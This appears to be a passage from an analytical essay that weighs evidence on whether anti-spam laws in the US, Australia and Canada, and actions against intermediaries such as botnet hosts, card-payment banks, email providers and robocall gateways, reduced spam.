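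The enforcement measures that seem to matter also vary by outcome. *Malicious Spam* (Kigerl, 2015) found little effect on fraud in the same messages, but larger damages awards and more arrests were associated with fewer links to malicious software. Financial penalties therefore seemed to reduce one of the more harmful forms of spam but not its total volume. In *Email spam origins* (2016), trials and media attention were associated with less spam from the United States. Each kind of enforcement may change a different habit, but running many tests on one dataset can also produce this sort of pattern by chance.

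The opposite results for detention are especially suspect. Reports of detentions and days in detention measure nearly the same thing, and a regression that includes two such measures can easily give one a positive sign and the other a negative sign even if neither has much effect. Kigerl's idea that short sentences embolden spammers might be right, but he proposed it to explain a result he had already seen.

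Measuring enforcement from news reports causes a different problem. Journalists probably write more about arrests when spam is annoying their readers, so coverage could rise with spam even if arrests had no effect on it. That would explain the link between reports of detentions and more spam without assuming that detentions emboldened spammers. It would not explain why Kigerl found less spam associated with trials and convictions, because extra coverage in bad months would link enforcement to more spam.

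If those findings are real, deterrence is only one possible explanation. A few people sent an enormous amount of spam, and someone like Ralsky may stop because he is in custody or because his lawyer advises him to stop until the trial is over. Spam would then fall even if no other sender became more cautious. The law would still deserve some credit, but the benefit would depend on catching the biggest senders and keeping them out of business, and tougher sentences for minor senders would do little.

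### The likely size of the effect

Compliance with the act could have removed only a little of the spam that filtering companies counted. InformationWeek reports that MX Logic never found more than 7% of spam complying with the law, so compliant senders were too small a part of the total to change it much. That figure leaves out mailers who quit altogether, and nobody counted them. Prosecutions may have reduced spam more, since Kigerl's findings on trials and convictions are the best evidence that the act reduced spam at all, but he says the law went largely unenforced.

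The largest reduction consistent with Kigerl's first study is a halving of spam in January 2004. The surge that Chasin described at the end of 2006 would have erased even that reduction within a few months. A much smaller effect seems more likely, and the law could have increased spam.

CAN-SPAM probably helped people who unsubscribed from honest companies the most. FTC staff tested 100 leading online retailers in 2005 and found that 89% honored requests to stop emailing. Bait addresses and a filtering company's spam share can't measure that benefit, and no one seems to have estimated how many messages the law prevented this way.

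## Did anti-spam laws move spam offshore or into criminal hands?

Kigerl's monthly counts don't show whether spam moved from one group of senders to another. They would have looked the same if every bulk mailer in Michigan had quit in January 2004 and someone in Moscow had started sending the same number of messages. Matwyshyn (2006), in *Penetrating the Zombie Collective*, argued that American spammers were moving to less regulated countries as prosecutions began, and that spam had become "primarily a vehicle for criminal activity". If she was right and anti-spam laws were the reason, those laws might have raised total harm even though most covered firms obeyed them.

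### What a spam message's address reveals

Companies that rank countries as sources of spam usually rely on IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. When an office worker sends an email, it goes to her provider's mail server and from there to the recipient's provider. Each server adds a line to the message's header recording the IP address the message came from, so the header shows roughly where she is.

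A hijacked computer in a botnet can act as its own mail server and deliver spam straight to the recipient's provider, as the Federal Trade Commission explained in 2005. The spammer's instructions to that computer travel separately, so the header leads back only to the hijacked machine. The rankings would therefore have counted Ralsky's spam as Brazilian if he had sent it from Michigan through hijacked computers in Brazil, and Levashov's as American if he had sent it from St. Petersburg through computers in Ohio.

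A country can drop down the spam rankings because its spammers quit, because they switched to machines abroad, or because its households installed better security software.

The FTC interviewed providers and technologists and found no reliable statistics on how much spam came from marketers outside the United States. MX Logic called the published figures "cloudy and murky". People defined the "origin" of spam differently. Some went by the machines that sent it, and others by the language of the message, the country hosting the advertised website, or where they believed the spammer lived.

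Some defendants in the FTC's cases appeared to be foreign but were not. Creaghan Harry operated from the United States but used computers around the world to send spam, forwarded the proceeds to Latvia and gave a Swedish contact address. Another group of American defendants ran a company registered in Cyprus. Putting records and money abroad made these defendants harder to investigate, because the FTC could not compel foreign companies to hand over information, but the defendants remained within reach of American courts.

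Cloudmark (2015) describes a possible example on a much larger scale. Acquinity, a Florida company, made more than $100 million a year at its peak and employed hundreds of people. Soon after the FTC sued it, the number of Romanian addresses sending spam began to fall sharply. Romania had for several years been a haven for spammers who avoided being blocked by spreading each mailing over many addresses. Cloudmark raised the possibility of a link but did not prove one. If there was a link, a lawsuit in the United States removed spam that had been counted as Romanian in the rankings.

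### The American share

Kigerl looked for a move offshore in the same bait-address messages he used to measure volume. His software took the IP address lowest in each header, which should be the earliest, and looked up its country. About 46% of the messages he could place came from American addresses. He estimated that this share rose by 2.6 percentage points after CAN-SPAM took effect (p = .667) and concluded that the law had no effect on where spam appeared to come from.

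The estimate is too imprecise to show whether the law moved spam offshore. Its standard error was 5.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 14. Kigerl's data are therefore consistent with the law having cut the American share from 46% to 37%. Spammers can also add false lines at the bottom of a header, where his software looked, and the software could not detect them. Kigerl called the findings on origin "inconclusive".

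Matwyshyn relied on figures from the security company Sophos, which put the American share of spam at 42.5% in 2004 and about 23% in mid-2006. The share would have fallen by the same amount if spam from American addresses had stayed level while spam from everywhere else grew 2.5-fold, so the drop alone doesn't show that spammers moved offshore.

Hijacked computers seem to explain much of the drop, judging by other numbers in her article. She puts the United States at roughly 65% of the world's most prolific spammers, 19% of its hijacked computers and 23% of its spam. The country's share of spam is close to its share of hijacked computers and far below its share of spammers. The 65% figure dates from January 2004, so some of those spammers could have left by 2006. But she also cites a list from Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, which she consulted in August 2006. According to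 Spamhaus, about 200 spammers sent 80% of all spam, and most of them lived in the United States. Many American spammers seem to have stayed in the country and sent their spam through computers abroad.

Kigerl later linked trials and media attention to less American spam, but this could mean that nervous spammers rented foreign machines and enforcement changed only where the spam appeared to come from. His work on deterrence counts against this explanation, because trials were also associated with less spam in total, and spam that had moved abroad would still have reached his bait addresses. Both results come from the same messages, so they support each other less than two independent studies would.

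### Australia

Tracking known spammers is a better way to see who left than counting addresses. Three months after Australia's penalties began, Spamhaus' *Follow Australia!* (2004) reported that the country's known spammers were keeping a low profile. Many appeared to have almost stopped, and at least one had left the country. On this account, more of them stopped or nearly stopped than left.

But Spamhaus wanted other governments to copy the Australian law and called CAN-SPAM "disastrous". Three months is also a short time, and anyone who checked on Ralsky during his pause at the end of 2003 would have counted him as a success.

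The Australian government preferred to cite the country's rank among sources of spam. *Act continues to can spam, Gov says* (techpartner.news, 2006) reports that Australia had dropped from 10th to 23rd since enforcement began, and that all of Australasia accounted for less than 0.8% of the world's spam. By 2013 Australia was 44th, according to Barwick's *Spam Act notches up 10 years* (2013). These are good results for a country that wants to stop exporting spam, but a country's rank also depends on how much spam other countries send. Australia could have fallen 34 places without sending less spam if 34 other countries had overtaken it.

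Australians had less to gain in their own inboxes. If they received spam from the same mix of countries as everyone else, and Australia's share of it fell from 2% to 0.8%, about one spam message in a hundred would disappear. The real reduction was probably larger for adverts, since Australian shops write mostly to Australians, and smaller for pills and scams.

Officials broadly accepted this. At a Senate hearing summarised in 2010 by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ACMA said the act had given it great powers at home but that material from abroad remained a problem. In 2013 ACMA's chairman told reporters that Australians were less bothered by spam than ever, and credited consumer education, industry innovation and better filters. James Turner, an industry analyst, told Barwick that Australia had cleared out its own backyard while "the neighbours are still free to throw trash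 over the fence".

ACMA's enforcement record is further evidence of this. In ten years the agency carried out 126 investigations, which led to 50 formal warnings, 23 enforceable undertakings and 17 infringement notices. Three court cases brought almost A$30 million in penalties. The recent targets Barwick names are McDonald's, for a website feature that let customers email their friends, and the company behind the GraysOnline shopping sites.

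Some of the benefit of anti-spam laws went to other countries. In one early CAN-SPAM case, the FTC pursued people in Australia responsible for illegal spam about health and diet products that reached Americans. An Australian agency supplied information and helped serve court papers on the defendants. When a spammer targets only foreigners, a law in his own country that stops him mostly benefits people abroad.

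### Canada

People have interpreted the figures on Canada's opt-in law, CASL, in opposite ways. Cloudmark compared email before and after July 2014 and found that spam leaving Canada fell 37% and email reaching Canadians fell 29%. ITBusiness.ca's *CASL reduces spam received by Americans, but not Canadians* (2015) adds that spam's share of the email Canadians received went from 16.5% to 16.6%, and says that the amount of spam they received did not change significantly. canadianmags, a blog for magazine publishers, suggested in *Anti-spam rules may have reduced use of email, but not spam* (2015) that the law may have increased spam.

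Both accounts confuse spam's share of email with its amount. For every 100 emails that Canadians received before the law, Cloudmark's figures imply the following:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All email | 100 | 71 | −29% |
| Spam | 16.5 | 11.8 | −29% |
| Other email | 83.5 | 59.2 | −29% |

If the amount of spam had stayed at 16.5 while the total fell to 71, spam's share would have risen to 23%. Cloudmark's summary, that "it wasn't just spam that went down", is also consistent with a fall in spam.

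Supporters of the law made a different mistake. *Report Demonstrates Initial Effectiveness of Canadian Spam Reduction Law* (2015), from the Canadian internet-policy clinic CIPPIC, correctly says that Canadians received 29% less spam, but only because it treats all the email Cloudmark counted as if it were spam. It then multiplies 29% by 16% and concludes that fraudulent and other hard-core spam fell by only about 5%. That product is the number of spam messages lost per 100 emails of every kind, not the percentage drop in spam, which was 29%.

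It is less clear that the law caused all of this decline. According to ITBusiness.ca, 53% of the spam Canadians received came from the United States, so at most 47% came from Canada. If Canadian senders cut their spam to other Canadians by the same 37% as their spam overall, that would have removed at most 17% of what Canadians received. The rest of the fall, at least 12 points, would have come from senders abroad. American companies with Canadian customers may have become more careful, or spam may have been declining for reasons unrelated to Canada. Cloudmark compared two periods but had no comparison country without a new law.

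Cloudmark's figures also describe only its own customers' email. A spam share of 16.5% is far below the 60% or more that filtering companies commonly reported a decade earlier, perhaps because other defences blocked most botnet spam before Cloudmark's software could count it. If so, its sample overrepresents the senders a law can influence.

Americans gained the most from the fall in Canadian spam, because 78% of it had been going to them. If the 37% cut applied equally to every destination, for every 100 spam messages Canada had been sending, about 29 fewer reached the United States and 8 fewer reached everywhere else, including Canada. Ken Simpson, who ran a Vancouver anti-spam company, told ITBusiness.ca that offshore spammers did not seem deterred but that anyone in a grey area was taking steps to avoid trouble. Cloudmark likewise said the law had failed to stop professional spammers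 who sold bootleg drugs and diet pills, but had stopped marketers from building their lists with checkboxes that people were likely to miss.

Where spamming organisations are based helps show whether Canadian spammers moved. Geist's *Better Marketing and Reduced Spam* uses a Spamhaus register of the world's 100 largest spamming organisations, which together sent about 80% of all spam. Seven of them were in Canada when the law took effect and two were three years later. By 2019 there were none, according to the Government of Canada. Botnets don't distort this count because it is based on the location of the people behind the spam.

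A group could have dropped off the Canadian list by closing, by moving abroad, or by being too small to stay in the top 100. Geist, who had served on a national task force on spam, writes that the law's designers expected heavy penalties to make big spammers shut down or move elsewhere. Canada gains in either case, but the rest of the world gains only if they shut down. Geist does not say where the seven went, but the register follows organisations by name, so old copies could show whether any of them reappeared in another country.

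About 24 of the 29 missing emails in the table were not spam. Keith Rose, a lawyer quoted by canadianmags, inferred that some organisations were abandoning email because they feared the penalties. Cloudmark thought that much of the lost mail was marketing to people who had never properly agreed to it. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a Canadian official described a survey in which 49% of marketers said the law had no impact on their email programme, 23% called the impact minimal and 27% called it significant or dramatic. Geist cites a marketing agency's finding that the number of email campaigns rose after the law. Firms may have been sending more campaigns to shorter lists.

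Canadians still get plenty of spam, even though none of the biggest spamming organisations is Canadian any more. The CRTC (2025), the regulator that leads enforcement, received 152,603 complaints between April and September 2025, or 5,869 a week. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reports more than 1.1 million complaints in the law's first four years, or about 5,300 a week. It also reports a survey in which 57% of Canadians said they often received messages trying to trick them into clicking harmful links or giving up private data. The complaint figures can't show that spam has increased, because people may complain more as they learn where to do it.

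### Who obeyed CAN-SPAM

The idea that spam passed into criminal hands rests partly on how few spammers obeyed the law, though big retailers mostly did. FTC staff used three new email accounts to sign up for promotions from 100 leading retailers, watched the accounts for six weeks, and then asked the retailers to stop. Chief Marketer's *FTC Sees High Level of Can Spam Compliance* reports that 89 firms honored all three requests and 93 honored at least some.

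MediaPost's *Just An Online Minute... FTC* called the results "hardly surprising", since major retailers have too much at stake. The FTC also had no comparable test from before the law, so nobody knows how many of the 89 would have stopped anyway. Matwyshyn cites an FTC study from before CAN-SPAM, which found that spammers ignored at least 63% of requests to be taken off a list, but that study did not concentrate on well-known retailers.

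For spam in general, Kigerl cites Grimes (2007), who checked samples of unsolicited adverts against three of the act's requirements: a subject line that indicated what the message was selling, a physical address, and a working unsubscribe method. The share that met all three fell from 14.3% of 1,133 messages in June 2004 to 5.7% of 801 in September and October 2006. The samples did not include obvious scams such as fake bank emails, so the fall was among messages that at least advertised something for sale.

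| Grimes's samples | 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Working way to unsubscribe | 35.5% | 11.5% |
| Advertiser's physical address | 33.8% | 10.4% |
| Subject line that indicated the product | 44.8% | 47.3% |
| All three | 14.3% | 5.7% |

Subject lines hardly changed. Compliance fell for the two requirements that make a sender easier to trace or refuse. We would expect this if mailers were going into hiding, but other explanations also fit.

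Each account received roughly 950 unsolicited adverts a month in both 2004 and 2006, which is some evidence that the share of compliant adverts fell because there were fewer of them, and not only because illegal spam grew. On these rough figures, compliant adverts fell from about 140 to about 55 per account each month. But the 2004 sample came from five accounts and the 2006 sample from only two of them, and the other three may have attracted a different mix of adverts.

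Honest senders may also have disappeared from these inboxes because the law was working. If a person unsubscribes from every sender who offers a working link, compliant mail stops and criminal mail continues, so the compliant share falls even though no sender has become less honest.

Grimes had no sample from before the law, and his 2004 figure is hard to reconcile with other data. Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reports that MX Logic checked 10,000 spam messages a week during 2004 and found that only 0.54% complied in July, one month after Grimes's first sample. Compliance then rose to 4% in October and 7% in December. From these figures alone, one would have concluded that spammers were slowly starting to comply.

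Kigerl's archive goes back to 1998, before CAN-SPAM. He used software to search each message for "unsubscribe" or "opt-out", and a human coder agreed with its results on almost all of a test sample. He estimated that about 13% of spam had such wording before the law and about 7% afterwards. The p-value was .075, so he reported no effect by the usual 5% standard, though a fall of that size would be large in practice. The software could not check whether unsubscribe links worked. The share of messages with a physical address barely changed.

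His third measure, whether any significant word in the subject line also appeared in the message, fell by a statistically significant 9 points after the law. This is weak evidence against CAN-SPAM because the software's results often differed from the human coder's, and because the decline began in early 2002, almost two years before the law took effect.

### More dangerous spam

In 2005 the FTC reported that the content of spam was changing too, from messages advertising products to messages that could do more harm. Some carried malicious software that could record everything a person typed or use the computer to send more spam. Phishing, in which a message pretends to come from a bank or another trusted business to get personal details, was growing fast. An industry group counted 176 separate phishing attacks in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005, an 80-fold increase, though part of it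 may reflect more people learning where to report them.

CAN-SPAM did not cover most of this. Its requirements apply to messages that advertise something or concern an existing transaction, and the FTC's view is that a phishing email does neither. Other laws already made phishing illegal, and the FTC and federal prosecutors had used them. A mailer who switched from adverts to phishing in 2004 was therefore no longer covered by the new act but was still subject to older laws that carried more stigma and heavier penalties.

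Sexually oriented messages, by contrast, fell from 23% of the email one large provider received in the first two months of 2004 to 6% in the same months of 2005, the provider told the FTC. Under the act, such messages had to carry a warning label from May 2004, and the FTC and prosecutors brought cases over them. Some people the agency interviewed thought sending pornographic spam had become risky. The FTC also credited better filters and would not attribute the fall to any single cause. If the law did deter these senders, some may have switched to advertising something else, and the totals don't show how many.

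### Did the law drive senders into crime?

Ralsky, who promised to comply with the law but turned to fraud instead, is the best evidence that anti-spam laws moved spam into criminal hands. Levashov is a counterexample, because he was running botnets years before Congress acted. Two cases are too few to tell which path was more common.

Much spam was already deceptive in 2003. The FTC examined 1,000 spam messages that April and found signs of falsity in the sender line, subject line or text of 66% of them (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Matwyshyn cites an August 2003 news report on spammers' tricks as evidence of the merger of spammers and virus writers, and an October 2003 report on a service that hid spammers' websites behind hijacked computers. CAN-SPAM's ban on mailing through hijacked computers shows that Congress already knew about the problem.

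By September 2004, nine months after CAN-SPAM took effect, 60% to 80% of spam came from hijacked computers, according to estimates the FTC collected. The law could have raised that share, but it would be surprising if mailers trying to avoid it had built most of an industry that size in nine months.

Filters gave spammers a strong reason to use botnets, with or without a law. In 2003 spammers commonly relied on open relays, which are badly configured mail servers that forward anyone's messages. Governments and internet providers then persuaded many owners to close them. Some providers told the FTC that they were refusing more than 80% of incoming email at the point of connection because it came from addresses that spammers were known to use. A botnet of thousands of hijacked home computers gives a spammer a constant supply of addresses that nobody has blocked yet. The FTC described botnets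 as a way for spammers to improve their odds of reaching inboxes. If these technical measures were the main reason spammers turned to botnets, the shift would have happened under a weaker law or none.

A monthly record of the share of spam sent from hijacked computers, running from about 2002 to 2006, would help separate these explanations. If the law pushed spammers into using botnets, that share should have grown faster from around January 2004. The published estimates start too late and differ too much to test this. One provider estimated 75% in 2004 and MX Logic estimated 48% in 2005, but the difference is not good evidence that botnets were shrinking. Kigerl's archive, which has headers going back to 1998, might yield a usable series if someone could match the headers against old lists of hijacked addresses.

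A sharper test would compare spammers by country. CAN-SPAM threatened Americans much more than Russians, while filters affected both equally. If the law pushed spammers toward botnets, Americans should have switched faster than Russians in 2004. Spamhaus's register could supply names and countries, but a researcher would also need to know how each person sent spam before and after the law. No one seems to have done such a study.

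Canada provides a partial test because its law took effect in 2014, when botnets were already cheap and well established. If strict consent rules had driven many marketers into crime, Canadians should have received more spam afterwards, or spam should at least have made up a larger share of their email. Over the first eight months, Cloudmark found about 29% less spam and no change in its share of email. This is the best evidence against a large-scale move into crime, though Cloudmark may not have counted botnet spam that other filters had already blocked.

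The number of honest senders who could turn to deception also limits how much the laws could have increased deceptive spam. In the FTC's 2003 sample, 34 of every 100 spam messages showed no sign of falsity. If every one of those senders had turned to deception in 2004 and kept sending the same amount, deceptive spam would have grown by about half. Phishing grew far more than that, and many of those senders actually obeyed the law or quit.

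Mailers who turned to crime could still have sent much more spam than before. Matwyshyn reports that in the summer of 2004 a network of 10,000 hijacked computers cost about $500, or five cents a machine. At that price, a handful of experienced mailers, with their lists and their knowledge of what people buy, could have replaced the spam of hundreds who gave up. The law probably explains only a small part of the rise in criminal spam, but Ralsky's group shows that even a few converts could do a lot of harm.

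## What reduced spam from senders the law could not reach?

In October 2010 a botnet called Grum sent out an email advertising Viagra. Its link used a web address registered in Russia and opened a shop hosted in Brazil, which sent buyers to a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later the pills arrived from India. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced this order and many others to find out which of the businesses involved a spammer would have most trouble replacing.

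American spam law could do little to the people behind that email. But to make money, they needed an email provider to accept the message and a bank to take the customer's payment, and to run the botnet, they needed a company to host the computers that controlled it. Each of these is an *intermediary*, a business that others need in order to act. Most measures that reduced spam from people like Levashov got an intermediary to refuse them. How long the reduction lasted depended largely on how easily the spammers could find another.

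### Refusing mail from hijacked computers

When a hijacked computer acts as its own mail server, its owner's internet provider never gets to inspect the spam. The computer sends it through port 25, a numbered channel that mail servers use to communicate with each other.

In June 2004 a group of large technology companies recommended that internet providers block or restrict their customers' use of port 25 and limit how many messages each customer could send. Blocking port 25 forces spam from a hijacked computer through the provider's own server, where the provider can scan it, and the sending limit prevents bulk mailing. One provider told the Federal Trade Commission that after it took both steps, spam from hijacked computers on its network fell to nearly zero in 2004.

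But the world had more than 10,000 internet providers by 2000, and a spammer could use machines on any network that had not made the change. Providers also had little incentive to make it. They paid for the work and got complaints from customers who ran their own mail servers, while most of the spam they stopped would have gone to other providers' customers.

Receiving providers could block spam without waiting for the rest of the world to act. Spamhaus publishes lists of IP addresses that belong to hijacked machines or that have no good reason to deliver mail directly, which are mainly home connections. A provider using these lists refuses connections from those addresses before any message arrives, whichever country the machine is in. According to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*, the lists stop most botnet spam. Spammers can't avoid this check by switching to another intermediary,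 because the only way to reach a Gmail user's inbox is through Gmail.

Some spammers responded by sending spam from hijacked computers through the servers of those computers' internet providers, which other providers trusted. AOL and others then began reading the individual computer's address, one line further down the message header, and limited how many messages they accepted from that computer, so the provider's other customers were not affected.

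Mail that passes these checks goes to a content filter, which scores each message for features typical of spam and compares the score with a threshold. A low threshold catches more spam but also more wanted mail. Providers made low thresholds tolerable by putting doubtful messages in a junk folder, where customers can still find misclassified mail.

Spammers continued despite these measures. Besides botnets, they turned to webmail accounts and hijacked blocks of internet addresses, according to Levchenko and colleagues. Filtering has lasted because providers keep changing it, and they pay for that work every year.

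### Rules that honest senders meet

The same arms race gave providers a reason to want honest senders to authenticate their mail. Email was built without any check on who sent a message. Under sender authentication, the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, or adds to each message a cryptographic signature that nobody else can produce. The recipient's provider checks each message against the domain's published record, so a message from a criminal who forges a bank's address fails the check.

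A spammer can still pass authentication by using their own domain, and Levchenko and colleagues found that many domains cost less than a dollar when bought in bulk. Authentication shows who sent a message but not whether the sender is honest. In 2005 the Federal Trade Commission therefore recommended combining it with reputation, a record of what each domain has sent before. A new domain has no record, so a filter can treat its mail as suspicious.

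Counting missing sender details against a message works badly while many honest senders skip authentication. Google complained in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that many bulk senders configure their systems poorly, which lets attackers hide among them. In the earlier example of a provider that receives 600 spam messages and 400 wanted ones, one in four messages without sender details is wanted. Once honest senders comply, that falls to one in 16, and a filter can count missing details heavily against a message.

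Google first required some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses, and said that the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%. In February 2024 it set stricter rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these senders must authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and avoid sending unwanted messages. In November 2025 Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules, some temporarily and some permanently. Yahoo introduced similar requirements in 2024.

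Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports Google's results for 2024 in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users were sent 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same change, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages remained.

These numbers measure compliance and are weak evidence of how much spam people saw. The count of unauthenticated messages falls when a shop fixes its settings or a spammer authenticates a throwaway domain, even if both send as much mail as before. Users benefit from what filters can do once mail is authenticated. Google said its first rule helped it block billions of malicious messages more precisely, but it did not publish a before-and-after count of spam in inboxes.

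Spammers have also found ways to send messages through services with good reputations. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes spammers who create a survey in Google Forms, write the scam into its description, and fill it in using the victim's email address. Google then emails the victim a notification containing the scam. Because the message comes from Google's servers, most filters treat it as authentic. Other spammers put fraudulent links in the name of an "organization" on OpenAI's platform and invited victims to join it. No email provider can block all mail from Google, but Google can close the accounts and change the form, so stopping this spam falls to the company whose service the spammer is using.

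### McColo and Rustock

In 2008, a Californian hosting company called McColo housed the control servers that sent orders to six major botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Years of complaints about McColo had achieved nothing. Then the Washington Post presented evidence to the two networks that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and both cut it off on 11 November. Hundreds of thousands of infected computers were still running but no longer received instructions.

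Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other organisations reported falls of 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus attributed the low figures to where others counted spam. A company that counted spam only after its blocklists had refused most botnet connections would not see the drop in those connections.

Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, observed this at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the disconnection, the provider on some days rejected 900,000 messages because they were addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. Blacklists also caught proportionately less than before. Much of the spam that disappeared was therefore the kind that simple checks already stopped, so a customer behind good filters might have noticed little difference.

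McColo found a reseller that reconnected it four days later, and the botnets began sending spam again, but that network also dropped McColo within hours. The operators then went elsewhere, and some control servers were soon moving to Russia. Many of them had been at another American host, Intercage, until it lost its connections that October, so this was their second move in about two months.

Spam volumes began to rise again within two weeks. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) cites Google data showing that they had returned to their previous level by the second half of March 2009. If spam fell by 60% and then recovered steadily over four months, the disconnection prevented about five weeks' worth of spam at the old rate. That is a large effect for two companies ending a contract. But Spamhaus expected the gangs to infect more computers to replace those they had lost, and assumed that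 the disconnection had harmed any police investigations of McColo's customers.

The recovery was quick because infected computers were cheap. Levchenko and colleagues put the price of a thousand at about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research on online crime, Thomas, Huang and colleagues conclude that attacks on botnets bring only temporary relief while hijacked machines are plentiful. They report that spam fell by over 35% after McColo and took five months to recover. The MegaD botnet was back to normal a month after its takedown. Google's researchers thought spammers had also learned from McColo and were building sturdier botnets that each sent less mail.

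The takedown of Rustock, then the largest spam botnet, seems to have gone better. A team led by Microsoft disabled its control servers in March 2011. The security company Commtouch estimated that spam fell 37%, from around 150 billion messages a day just before the takedown to 94 billion a day in the first quarter of 2012. CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* gives these figures and disputes the credit usually given to the takedown. Rustock had been sending 30 billion messages a day, so its disappearance could directly explain only a little over half of the 56 billion drop. Commtouch also credited other botnet takedowns and more prosecutions of spammers and sellers of fake pills and goods.

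Spam had peaked in May 2010, ten months before the takedown, and a large part of the fall came that autumn, when a Russian programme called Spamit closed. Spamit had paid spammers to advertise online pharmacies. Krebs on Security (2011), a news site about cybercrime, reports that spam from the Rustock botnet collapsed after the closure and made up less than 0.5% of the world total by the end of December. The botnet itself was still intact, and its operators kept using it for click fraud, in which infected computers generate fake clicks that advertisers pay for. They resumed sending pharmacy spam on 10 January 2011.

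This episode suggests that a botnet can stop sending messages when spam is no longer profitable, even if all its machines still work. It also suggests that the operators will look for other work, which spam counts don't measure. CircleID similarly reports that in the year after the Rustock takedown, spammers sent fewer messages but aimed more of them at particular people, often to infect their computers, while others moved to fake accounts on social networks. Harm from spam therefore probably fell by less than the 37% drop in messages.

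### Cutting off the money

Levchenko's team collected almost a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. They grouped the shops behind the links and bought goods from each group. With help from the banks that had issued their payment cards, they traced the payments for 76 purchases to 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for the shops advertised in more than 95% of the collected spam for pills, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

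The concentration matters because a bank was hard to replace. A spammer who lost a web address could buy another within minutes, and rented hosting started at $30 a month. A new account for card payments took days or weeks to set up, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. The team kept ordering for four months after the study and saw only one new bank.

Spammers depended on those accounts even if they never used them directly. Most worked on commission for "affiliate programmes", which ran the shops and paid spammers 30–50% of each sale they brought in. A programme that could not take card payments had no revenue to pay them with.

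Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks on the list. Card companies and trademark owners instead pressed the sellers' banks to close their accounts. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied this approach in *Priceless* (2012), using 429 successful purchases from 40 programmes over two years. A company whose products were being copied would place a test order and send the evidence to the card network, such as Visa. The network could identify the seller's bank from the payment and threaten it with fines or with losing the right to open such accounts. In most cases the account disappeared within 30 days. The programme could also forfeit more than $1 million, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months.

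McCoy and colleagues compared 48 accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not. All of them had stopped working, and the researchers looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme:

| Next purchase | Pills, no complaint | Pills, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
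| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Across pill and software programmes combined, complaints led programmes to change banks. After a complaint, 69% moved to a different bank and only about a tenth stayed with the same one, compared with 45% and 36% without a complaint. Complaints barely changed the share that stopped selling altogether, which was 21% with a complaint and 18% without. Pharmacies were less likely to stop after a complaint, but with only four cases that means little.

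Software sellers look different, at 38% (six of 16 accounts) against 18% (eight of 44), but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. What the sellers wrote is better evidence that they closed. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and asked them to stop sending customers. Someone wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", OEM being the trade's name for pirated software. A week later the same person reported that all the software programmes had closed, a slight overstatement, since at least two survived.

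Software sellers were a small target. McCoy and colleagues followed only 15 programmes selling software, most of which had been taking payments through the same four banks. A single large software maker complained about every programme and then pursued each new account they opened, so even a bank that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take them on. One of the four banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, also collapsed in an unrelated fraud scandal at about the same time, which probably caused some of the disruption.

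The two programmes that survived had stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept pirating other firms' software. Only a brand's owner could complain, so the company no longer had grounds to do so. Other software makers could have complained but didn't.

Pharmacies had more money and more banks, and nobody pursued all of them in the same way. Some kept accounts at several banks so that they could keep selling if they lost one. Others replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, hoping that the brand's owner would then have no grounds for complaint. Many hid what they sold. When the study began in 2010, almost 90% of their transactions carried the correct code for pharmaceuticals. In June 2011 Visa classed those codes as high risk and tightened its rules for banks that accepted such sellers. By the last two months of the study, sellers were disguising close to 70% of transactions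 as groceries, cosmetics or something else.

The programmes also tried to keep out test buyers, and lost real customers as a result. Some phoned to confirm first orders, and others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through after a programme demanded photo identification. Another wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Programmes that tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards had little success, at least among software sellers.

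McCoy and colleagues counted accounts, not emails, so their study cannot show how much spam the complaints prevented. Pharmacies that stayed in business at lower profit may have bought less advertising, or more to make up for lost sales. McCoy and colleagues describe a campaign that closed most of one small trade and made a larger one less profitable, but had to continue for the effect to last.

### Foreign robocalls

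A robocall is an automated phone call that plays a recorded message. Like spam, it costs almost nothing to send from abroad, and the caller can make an American number appear on the recipient's phone. But a foreign call has to enter the American phone network through a gateway provider, a US-based company that receives calls directly from a foreign phone company.

In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, found that its existing rules were not enough to stop foreign robocalls and placed new duties on gateways. Gateways must verify the caller ID on internet calls that arrive without verification. Perkins Coie's *FCC Requires Gateway Providers to Combat Foreign-Based Robocalls*, a law firm's summary, adds that they must block illegal traffic when the FCC tells them to, know the company that is passing them calls, and respond within 24 hours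 to traceback requests, in which investigators ask where a call came from. In January 2024 the FCC required all voice providers to make sure that the company immediately before them in the chain is not carrying large amounts of illegal traffic.

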